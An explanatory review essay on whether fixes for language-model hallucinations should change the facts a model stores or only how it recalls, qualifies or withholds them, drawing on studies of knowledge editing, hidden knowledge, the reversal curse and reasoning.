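# Should factuality fixes change what a language model knows, or only how it expresses what it knows?

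## The question, and the steps from a stored fact to an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that fix how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training sets these numbers, rather than developers entering facts by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and gives the model a broad base of information. Post-training then fits the model for a purpose, such as answering questions as an assistant. Developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on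 a smaller, chosen set of examples, or they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't.

Anything the model states about the world without looking it up comes from those weights, and some of it is false. People usually call these false statements "hallucinations", but researchers use the word loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences. Only 35% of the papers defined it as a confident or plausible error, which is roughly the definition they want everyone to adopt. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use it even more narrowly, to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before fine-tuning.

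Developers who want a language model to make fewer false statements can add missing facts to its weights and correct wrong ones. Or they can leave the stored facts alone and change how the model recalls, selects, qualifies or withholds them. People disagree about whether the second approach is enough, and whether it reduces false statements or merely hides them.

### One question, five steps

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The answer is Oasis. Suppose a model replies "The Stone Roses" with no sign of doubt. The steps between training and that reply are storing the fact, recalling it, judging how certain the answer is, deciding whether to answer, and choosing the words. Any of these steps may have gone wrong.

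An answer can first go wrong at storage. The weights may hold no link between the Boardwalk and Oasis, because the training text hardly covered it or because the model is too small to keep it. They may also hold a false link, learnt from a page that got the story wrong. The model still predicts an answer, and another well-known Manchester band is a likely one.

A model may also have stored the link but fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the "reversal curse", where a model can answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk but can't name the band when asked who played their first gig there. Surrounding text can also disrupt recall. *HACK* (2025) added innocuous scene-setting before questions, such as a few lines about two students named Alice and Bob preparing for a general knowledge test, to try to draw wrong answers from models that had the knowledge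 to answer correctly.

When a name is doubtful, the model needs an internal signal that separates a fact from a guess, and this signal can mislead. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) hypothesizes that a model's internal states mainly reflect how it uses its stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. If that is right, a guess of "Stone Roses" based on real associations with Manchester could produce internal states much like those of a real memory.

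Researchers have observed the decision whether to answer more directly than any other step. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and makes the model say it lacks the information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" signal that switches the circuit off, so the model answers. The circuit stays on when the question is about an unknown "Michael Batkin", and the model declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" signal by hand, the model stated that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. A familiar club name might cause the same error in the Boardwalk case.

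The last step is wording the answer. A model that answers with only a weak guess could still write "possibly The Stone Roses". *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that current models are poor at conveying such uncertainty, so they tend to state the guess without qualification.

The reader sees the same three words in every case. An accuracy score doesn't identify the cause either, since it only records that the answer was wrong. Of the five steps, bad storage or bad recall produces the wrong name, while the judgement of certainty, the decision to answer and the wording determine only whether the model gives that name and how confidently. A confident error of this sort has therefore usually passed at least two points where a fix could have caught it, which is why people can recommend quite different repairs for the same error.

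The order of these steps is also a simplification. In Anthropic's account, the model in effect commits to answering because a name is familiar, and only then makes up the content.

### Where a fix acts, and what it changes

Researchers usually sort fixes by where they act. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) divides methods for updating facts into those that modify the model's parameters and those that preserve them. Yona and colleagues separate interventions made during training from those made at inference, when the trained model is used. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works related to fixes for a frozen model, one whose parameters don't change. These fixes act on the evidence supplied to the model, the scores of candidate words, the model's internal states, the claims in a finished draft, or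 the decision whether to answer.

None of this settles what a fix changes. A developer can alter parameters without meaning to touch a single fact, and can give a frozen model a new fact just by putting it in the prompt. Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of fix:

| | Changes the facts | Changes their expression |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts on the parameters** | Model editing: rewriting weights so that the Boardwalk question yields "Oasis" | Training the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer |
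| **Acts on the running model** | In-context editing: adding text with the corrected fact to the prompt | Sampling several answers and withholding the reply if they disagree |

The top right cell causes most of the confusion. Training a model to say "I don't know" changes its parameters, sometimes a great many of them, but the developer means to change only when the model answers. Ordinary training doesn't enforce that limit. It changes whichever weights reduce the error on the training examples, whether they store facts or shape how the model expresses them. Kaplan and colleagues offer some evidence that the two can be separated. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on a mix of facts it already had and facts it did not. When they updated only the attention layers, which move information between words, the model learnt the question-and-answer format but only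 about 1% of the new facts. When they updated all the parameters, it learnt about 95% of them.

The bottom left cell is odd in another way, because strictly speaking nothing in storage changes there. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual requirements for an edit. The model must give the revised fact when asked directly, stay consistent with it when the question is paraphrased or depends on it, and behave exactly as before on everything unrelated. These requirements all concern outputs, so a frozen model with the right text in its prompt can meet them while the old fact remains in its weights. The model may then give the old fact again when a prompt lacks the correction.

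### The expression-only view and its rivals

The expression-only view holds that factuality fixes should change how a model conveys the facts it has stored, but not the facts themselves. It allows even heavy post-training, as long as the stored facts don't change. It counts better recall as a change in expression, because the model had already stored the fact.

The best argument for changing only how a model expresses what it knows is that the model already stores most of the facts. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest, among them GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when given the original surrounding text. The same models failed on between a quarter and a third of the facts when asked ordinary questions. When they could first generate text for themselves, which researchers call thinking, the failures fell to 11–12%.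 If models already store that many of the facts, teaching them more looks like effort in the wrong place.

Kim and colleagues found something similar in weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They re-asked questions that a model had got wrong, using about ten other wordings and adding no hints. For 62% of the wrong answers, some rewording or change of settings produced the right one. Seven existing methods built on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30% of these recoverable errors that they flagged, compared with about 4% of the errors that no rewording had corrected.

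In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts lowered the model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on old facts that it had previously answered reliably. Fine-tuning on familiar facts alone did no such harm. These results suggest that correcting what a model stores risks losing answers it already gets right, which developers can avoid by changing only how it expresses what it knows.

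Calderon and colleagues supply much of this case but don't fully hold the view. They write that recall failures call for work in post-training and encoding failures for work in pre-training, such as larger models or wider data. This leaves room for the first rival view, that developers must correct missing or false facts where they are stored. Better recall can't produce a fact the model never stored. A false fact is a bigger problem for the expression-only view than a missing one, because every later step can work and the answer will still be wrong. The model can recall the fact, correctly assign high confidence to its recall, and state the fact plainly. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, start from this worry that models inherit outdated information and errors from their training text.

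The 95–98% figure does not measure how many of a model's stored facts are wrong or out of date. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that do not change with time, from a source they treat as reliable, and designed their benchmark to measure how many of those facts a model has stored. The argument that teaching a model new facts damages it has also weakened. In the same study that measured the 15-point loss, Kaplan and colleagues tried self-distillation, a training method that penalises the model for drifting from its own earlier outputs. It cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model learnt nearly as many new facts as it did without the method.

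Still, supplying facts does not reliably correct errors. Kim and colleagues found that methods drawing on external knowledge corrected only about 20% of the errors that no rewording could fix, though this was well above the share that other methods corrected.

The other rival view is that developers need both kinds of fix. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions so far has come from giving models more facts, and that this work should continue, but that there will always be a boundary beyond which a model is guessing. They want models to signal that boundary in words. That would still leave "honest mistakes", where the model is confident and wrong, and they think only more knowledge can fix those. Matching the fix to the type of error seems the natural default. Anyone who favours changing only expression has to show either that honest mistakes are few, or that correcting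 them does more harm than good.

### Three meanings of "masking"

Output-side fixes change what a model says or withholds, and are not meant to change the facts it has stored. The usual objection is that they mask the problem, meaning that they lower the measured number of false statements while the cause remains. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), for example, a lawyer for the privacy group objects that AI companies cannot simply "hide" false information that they continue to process internally. Masking can happen in three different ways.

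A model can make fewer errors simply by answering fewer questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives figures for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. If o4-mini had declined questions at random until it too answered only 48% of them, its errors would have dropped to about 36% of all questions and its right answers to about 12%, with no improvement in the model. Declining more questions could therefore account for most of the fall in errors, but not all of it. The newer model got nearly as many questions right as the older one, so it must also have been better at choosing which questions to decline, or have known different things.

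Yona and colleagues call the pure form of this "sliding along the existing tradeoff curve", and propose testing whether the new method gives more right answers than the old one at the same error rate. Without a check like this, the numbers can be very misleading. On one knowledge test in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* rankings, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67%.

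Masking can also mean that a false or outdated fact stays in the weights and returns under other wording or under pressure. This can happen after editing the weights as well as after blocking a prompt. Gu and colleagues describe an edited model that gave the new answer, "DC Universe", when it answered freely, but the old one, "New Gods", when it had to choose between them in a multiple-choice question. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports the same weakness in Llama 3 8B. After fine-tuning, the model gave the new answer every time it was asked directly, but putting suitable text before the question brought the original answer back in 29% to 49% of cases, depending on the kind of text. Masking is therefore a problem for both kinds of fix. A fix meant to change what the model stores can turn out to have changed only what it expresses, and checking for this requires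 asking the question in different ways.

Finally, the error may remain, but with a hedge added. "Possibly The Stone Roses" still names the wrong band. Whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. If only confident errors count, a developer can reduce the number of hallucinations without correcting any answers. In tests by Kim and colleagues, when the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of wrong answers were confident errors that no rewording of the prompt corrected. Adding one instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain reduced that figure to 4%. The share that some rewording could correct barely changed, from 62% to 64%, and nearly all the rest moved into a separate category for expressed uncertainty. That category is broad, because a question with no right answers enters it if the model expresses doubt under even one of the tested prompts,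 even if it confidently asserts the falsehood under all the others.

Yona and colleagues would reply that a hedged error is a hypothesis for the reader to consider, not a hallucination. This has some merit, because "possibly" gives the reader a reason to check that a bare assertion doesn't. But the argument holds only if the model hedges more on answers that are more likely to be wrong. If it is as likely to put "possibly" before Oasis as before The Stone Roses, the reader can't tell which answer to check.

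## What it means for a model to know a fact

Changing only how a model expresses what it knows requires a distinction between knowledge and expression. If the distinction is wrong, a fix that seems to improve expression may actually teach the model something, or vice versa. Researchers have tried to make the distinction using the model's answers, its internal states, and its ability to recognise a right answer it can't produce. These tests can give different results for the same fact.

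### Judging by the answers

Calderon and colleagues look only at what a model writes, which lets them test commercial models whose weights are secret. They treat a fact as a statement that links two things in the order the source text mentions them. Suppose the source text includes the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk." The answer to a direct question is the club, which comes second in the text, and the answer to a reverse question is the band.

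The model answers each question eight times, and another model marks the replies as right or wrong. Replies that are only partly right, or that the marker can't judge, don't count. The question's grade is the share of the remaining replies that are right.

A model *encodes* a fact if its response to at least one of two training-like prompts gets a grade above 0.5. The first prompt is the article, cut off just before the name of the club, for the model to continue. The second replaces the unfinished sentence with a direct question. Calderon and colleagues added it because a model trained as an assistant may continue an article sensibly without mentioning the fact. A model *knows* a fact if its answers to four ordinary questions, two direct and two reverse, each get a grade above 0.5 when asked without the article.

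The definition of encoding needs only some prompt to work because one success is good evidence that the weights hold the fact, while a failure may only mean that the prompt was a poor cue. Knowing is a claim about reliability, so every question has to work and a single failure is enough to refute it. With made-up results for the Oasis example, the calculation looks like this:

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Not counted | Grade |
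|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article text, finish the sentence | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Article text, then a direct question | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Direct question, close to the article's wording | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Direct question, reworded | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Reverse question, close to the article's wording | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Reverse question, reworded | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |

This model encodes the fact, because the second row is above 0.5, but it doesn't know the fact, because the last row is exactly 0.5 and the grade has to be higher. With one more right reply in that row, the model would count as knowing it. Calderon and colleagues found that their overall results hold under other thresholds, but one reply can change the label on any single fact.

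The encoding test also has to rule out lucky guesses. Calderon and colleagues picked facts that the preceding text doesn't reveal, and they switched thinking off because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. But the text before the missing name typically ran to about 100 words, which can narrow the options even without containing the answer, so the test probably slightly overstates how many facts a model has encoded.

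"Knowing" in this sense includes a good deal of expression. If post-training helped the model answer reverse questions, the model would know more facts without storing any new ones. The expression-only view counts better recall as expression, so it has to define knowledge as what the model has encoded.

### Ranking answers from the inside

A model might also hold a fact that none of these prompts brings out. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looks for such facts by measuring how well a model ranks possible answers, whether or not it would write them.

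They collect plausible answers to a question and pair each right answer with each wrong one. A scoring function gives every answer a number, and their measure, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. A K of 1, which they call perfect knowledge, means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to words. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal score came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They conclude that the model has *hidden knowledge* when the internal score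 gives a higher K than any external score, by a statistically significant margin.

One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, had a 76% chance of answering "BMW" and about a 1% chance of answering "Volvo". Two of the six answers on the list, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were right, which made eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The plain probability of writing each answer ranked the right one higher in three pairs, the "True" test in five, and the probe in all eight.

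That counts as perfect knowledge by their definition, but it doesn't show confidence. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 47% chance of being right, "Volvo" 8% and "BMW Group" 6.5%. Luck could also produce the same result, since a random ordering of six answers puts the two right ones on top one time in fifteen.

Luck can't explain the results of the whole experiment. Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them. The probe beat the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and type of question. Its K was 40% higher on average, 14% higher for Llama and 57% higher for Gemma. These are relative differences in ranking, so they don't mean that 40% of the models' facts were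 hidden.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues then applied stricter conditions: no right answer in any wording among the samples, a probability below 1% for the reference answer, and a perfect ranking. 7.2% of the questions still met them. How much of this could be luck depends on how many different wrong answers each question had, because a random ranking is more likely to put the right answer first when the list is short.

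Their test also falls short of their definition. By the definition, knowledge is hidden only if the probe beats every possible external score, with K averaged over all wordings of the question. The experiment used three external scores and one wording, because each extra wording would have multiplied an already large amount of computation. Another prompt might have brought out some of the missing answers. Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be encoded facts that surface only in the right context, and they doubt that internal measures reliably show what a model encodes.

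### Recognising a fact before producing it

The "True" test in *Inside-Out* checks whether a model recognises a right answer, and it beat the other two external scores in every setting. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tracked recognition and production separately through training.

Researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They fine-tuned eight open models from four families on ten paraphrases of each fact, but never on questions. At intervals they asked the models to name the cure, and to say whether a proposed cure was right. Rejecting wrong proposals counted for half the recognition score, so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 50%.

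Every model learned to recognize the facts before it could produce them. For a while, the models could judge proposed answers well but produce almost none of them. More training on the same facts usually closed this gap. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the old facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point.

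Larger commercial models show a similar gap. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 about basketball scores from around 2013. It produced the right score about half the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Increasing the model's reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how often it produced the right answer.

Recognition is an easier task, because the question contains the answer and the model has only to choose between yes and no. It may also show less than it seems to. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed version of each fact, the models switched to producing the new answer but went on accepting the old one as well. A model that says yes to two incompatible answers has clearly met both, but its approval doesn't show which one it treats as true. (How deeply a model takes on a corrected fact is a separate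 question for anyone who edits its weights.)

When a model recognises a fact but can't produce it, it's unclear whether the model needs to be taught the fact or helped to express it. Calderon and colleagues found that models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when the questions were multiple choice, and concluded that the models had stored the link and failed only to recall it. In experiments by Davidson and colleagues, more training on the fact itself closed the gap between recognition and production, which looks like teaching rather than better expression. Their facts came in short, clean sentences during fine-tuning, so pre-training may work differently. Still, a model that recognises a fact but can't produce it may have only partly learnt it.

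### What philosophers would count as knowing

The idea that people know more than they show is an old one in linguistics. Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of it. Distraction and memory limits impair performance, so his theory describes an ideal speaker who has neither problem. Gekhman and colleagues cite the distinction as a possible parallel to hidden knowledge.

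The parallel works better for encoded facts than for the extreme cases in *Inside-Out*. A speaker who garbles a sentence when distracted can say it properly once the distraction passes. Similarly, a model gets an encoded fact right under at least one prompt. In the extreme cases, a model fails 1,000 times to name the author of a book even though the prompt contains only a plain question, so there is nothing in the prompt to distract it.

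Philosophers of mind disagree about whether belief requires anything to be stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes two main camps. Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal representation of it, and many add that the representation must be ready for use in reasoning and decisions. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being inclined to act and react in certain ways, regardless of internal structure.

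*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) defends a version of the second position. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, look there when thirsty, and feel surprised to find none. People often have only some of these tendencies. Schwitzgebel can't produce the last names of many college acquaintances but would recognise them if asked, which is close to what Davidson and colleagues found in models. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) discusses a memory of a name that fades over decades until only a prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, can bring it back.

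Schwitzgebel holds that once all of such a person's tendencies have been described, there is no further fact about whether the person "really" has the belief, and no inner store to check. If that is also true of models, the expression-only view is hard to defend, because training a model to answer reverse questions would change its tendencies and therefore what it believes. The view depends on something like the representationalist picture, in which the stored item stays the same while access to it improves.

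Schwitzgebel allows for excuses, so someone who keeps quiet about the beer because speaking would set off a bomb still believes it's there. If the same person denies having any beer, without lying or misunderstanding the question, we would naturally conclude that they don't realise it's there. A model that has a fact but declines to answer because of its training is closer to the first case, and a model that answers a plain question wrongly is closer to the second. The comparison is limited because Schwitzgebel's account is about people and gives conscious experience a central role.

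Knowledge usually has to meet stricter conditions than belief. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five philosophical definitions to language models and suggested how to test most of them:

| To know a fact, a model must | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Believe it, and believe everything that follows from it without contradiction | Ask about implied facts and look for conflicts |
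| Believe it with some justification | Check its reasoning, or trace the fact to training text |
| Have it in a "knowledge bank" | None that Fierro and colleagues recommend |
| Believe it because of an aim at truth, and not by accident | Look inside the model for signs of recall as opposed to guessing |
| Believe it in a way that supports correct predictions on relevant matters | Ask about relevant implied facts, and allow some errors |

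A claim also has to be true for a model to know it. Fierro and colleagues tried some of these tests on Llama 3 8B with the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed that platypuses are mammals and have fur. But it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. So it doesn't know the fact by the first definition. It meets the second because it gave sound reasons when asked to explain step by step, and the last because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right nearly all the time.

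Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The definition based on an aim at truth was the most popular among philosophers; 62% of them agreed with it, as did 57% of computer scientists. The "knowledge bank" drew the most disagreement, from 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. When asked whether the language models of the time knew things, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while computer scientists were almost evenly split (31% no, 34% yes).

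The tests used in research on factual errors require less than most of these definitions do. Calderon and colleagues check different wordings and directions but not implied facts, and Gekhman and colleagues say they leave them out too. A model could pass either test on a fact about platypuses and still contradict itself about whether they lay eggs.

Supporters of the expression-only view can defend it against most of this by stating it without the word "know". They need to claim only that the weights already hold enough to produce the right answer, so that nobody has to add it. The "knowledge bank" that the respondents disliked is the nearest of the five to their picture of stored facts, but they don't have to claim that storage amounts to knowledge.

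### Whether a probe finds the fact or supplies it

An encoded fact meets that condition, because the model wrote the answer itself. The case is weaker for a fact that only a probe can detect. A sceptic can say that if no ordinary prompt gets the model to state the fact, the model doesn't know it in any useful sense. The probe is also a trained classifier with its own parameters, so the knowledge may be in the probe rather than the model.

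Gekhman and colleagues have a good reply to the second worry. They kept the test facts out of the probe's training data, so a simple classifier trained on other companies and couples could not have learned from it who made the Volvo B58. They also had the probe rank answers to the same question. Ranking the right answer above all the other answers takes more than detecting when the model is unsure. Detecting uncertainty can be enough for a classifier that judges separate statements, and researchers often use probes this way to find errors.

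The probe's training also counts against the simple explanation that it merely learnt to favour likely answers. Its examples of right answers were ones the model gave when it picked the most likely word at each step, so a probe that had learnt only to favour likely answers should have placed an answer that never came up in 1,000 samples near the bottom.

A probe can still pick up something other than truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe retesting probes that another team had trained to detect what models believe. The probes had been over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had found some property that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

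Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, all of them matters of degree:

- **Accuracy:** it matches the truth on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it stays consistent when someone rephrases, negates or combines statements.
- **Uniformity:** it works the same way across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when it produces text.

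The probe in *Inside-Out* does well on accuracy, at least for ranking. The experiment used only one wording per question and four types of fact, so it provides little evidence about coherence or uniformity.

The condition about use is the most relevant to the sceptic's first worry. Researchers can test it by changing the internal state and watching the output. If they push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper for keeping off the rain, the model was probably relying on that state. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that such tests are still hard to run for beliefs in general, because nobody can fully explain how a model combines its beliefs with everything else that shapes its text.

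In the extreme cases, what the probe detects isn't enough to make the model give the answer even once in 1,000 tries, so the sceptic seems to be right that the model doesn't use it to answer the question. The model may use the same information for some other question, or a different prompt may bring the answer out. Until someone shows either, it's safer to say that the model's activations contain information about the answer than that the model knows it.

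The same problem limits what developers can do with hidden knowledge. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose the best of the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they also added the reference answer wherever it was missing from the samples, accuracy reached 32.0%. But a developer who already had the reference answer would not need to ask the model.

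## Facts that are stored but not recalled

Developers have more options when a model gets a fact right in one context and wrong in another. The weights already hold enough to produce the right answer, so the task is to get the model to give it whenever someone asks. How many errors this could remove depends on how common such facts are.

### How many facts models store but fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues counted them with WikiProfile, their benchmark of 2,150 Wikipedia facts. They sorted each model's facts into five profiles, according to whether the model had encoded the fact and whether it knew the fact with or without thinking. The results for four of the models were:

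| Profile | Meaning | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
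| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The strongest models therefore fail mostly because they don't recall facts they have encoded. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded about seven in eight of the facts it didn't know even with thinking.

The failure rates in the table are higher than a typical user would see, because a model has to answer both direct and reverse questions to count as knowing a fact. For the larger models without thinking, 40–50% of failures were on the reverse questions only. In those cases, a user who asked the direct question, such as where Oasis first played, would have got the right answer.

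In the Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more facts but can't necessarily access more of them. Recall failures rose partly because a model that stores more facts has more of them to fail on. As a share of the facts each model had encoded, direct recall rose from about 6% in the smallest Gemma to 47% in the largest, and it was 74% in Gemini-3-Pro. Larger models do recall better, but they still store many more facts than they directly recall.

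WikiProfile covers only facts from Wikipedia. Developers probably emphasize Wikipedia in training, and many other texts repeat what it contains. A model may have encoded far fewer of the facts in specialist manuals or local newspapers. The benchmark also leaves out facts that take several steps to work out. Lucky guesses may slightly inflate the encoding figures, which are based only on what the models write.

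### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models fail to recall rare facts more often than popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, taken from the most-visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Few of the errors that the strongest models make about Wikipedia occur because the model never learnt the fact, although researchers have usually assumed that this is why models get rare facts wrong. It still explains many errors in small models.

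Models have similar trouble with reverse questions. Berglund and colleagues described this reversal curse in 2024, and nearly all the models in WikiProfile still show it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones.

Calderon and colleagues believe that the models had learnt the link in both directions, because multiple-choice questions showed no such gap, but that doesn't quite follow. A model that has stored only the forward link, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, can still pick the band from a list of four by checking where each band first played, which requires only forward links. It can't do this without a list, because it has no band to start from.

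*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines the internal states of models that had overcome the reversal curse. Models that learnt facts in the form "A, then B" through ordinary next-word prediction got almost no reverse questions right. Training that hides words anywhere in a sentence and makes the model fill them in raised reverse accuracy on three sets of facts to between 17% and 100%, depending on the method and the facts. It worked only if the training sometimes hid A, so that the model practised producing A from B. Even then, the model's internal states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. The researchers conclude that the models had probably stored the fact and its reverse as two separate entries, though they looked only for simple (linear) relationships between the states.

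Other work also suggests that reversal failures depend on the order in which models learn the parts of a fact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models understand how relations reverse, and that showing them facts in both orders largely removes the failures. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reverse questions from near zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data.

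If a model needs a second entry to answer reverse questions directly, then training it to answer them directly adds to what it stores, and calling the result "better recall" is misleading. But a model may not need the second entry if it can think of candidate bands for itself and check each one. When GPT-5 could think before answering, the gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

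Ordinary rewording mattered much less than direction. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between questions that stayed close to the article's wording and more conversational ones, and found no significant difference. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that most wrong answers could be corrected by some rewording or change of settings, because a new wording can help a model recall one fact but stop it from recalling another, leaving the average unchanged. Kim and colleagues also used weaker models and counted a success if any one of many attempts worked.

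### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It added 20 points to Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts and 11 points to its recall of popular ones. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of those it had not encoded.

Thinking helps a model give the name of a club, though the reason is less obvious than it is for a long calculation. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by chance. It might let the model deduce the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve the stored fact.

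The models trained to think became right more consistently, which more variety can't explain. Deduction is harder to rule out, because a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it. Calderon and colleagues favour the third explanation mainly because single-step facts need little deduction.

The benefit of thinking may also depend on training. The Gemma 3 models had no special training in thinking and were only told to reason step by step. The three larger ones then became more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to give it in all eight.

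*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested recall failures differently, by giving a model the first token of the answer (a word or part of a word). In Llama 3.1 models, this cue corrected about 60% of the failures that thinking could also correct, and 27–34% of the others. This overlap fits the idea that thinking helps models recall stored facts, but both methods would also do better on answers that are easier to guess.

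Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tried to find out why thinking helps. They used models whose thinking can be switched on and off, and asked each question 100 times in each mode. Thinking increased the share of questions a model got right at least once. This share nearly doubled for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts was probably not the main reason thinking helped.

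One possible reason is that a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens before the answer gives it more chances to work the answer out. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This text contains no information, but accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions such as who wrote a given book.

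To check whether thinking mode alone explained the improvement, the researchers also tried the sentence just once in that mode. The longer version did better. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with more repetition up to about 2,000 tokens and then got worse.

The other reason is priming, which means that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts that Gemini-2.5-Flash had mentioned while thinking and removed any statement that answered the question. They then switched thinking off and gave the model the remaining facts along with the question. The model did considerably better than when it was given meaningless text of the same length.

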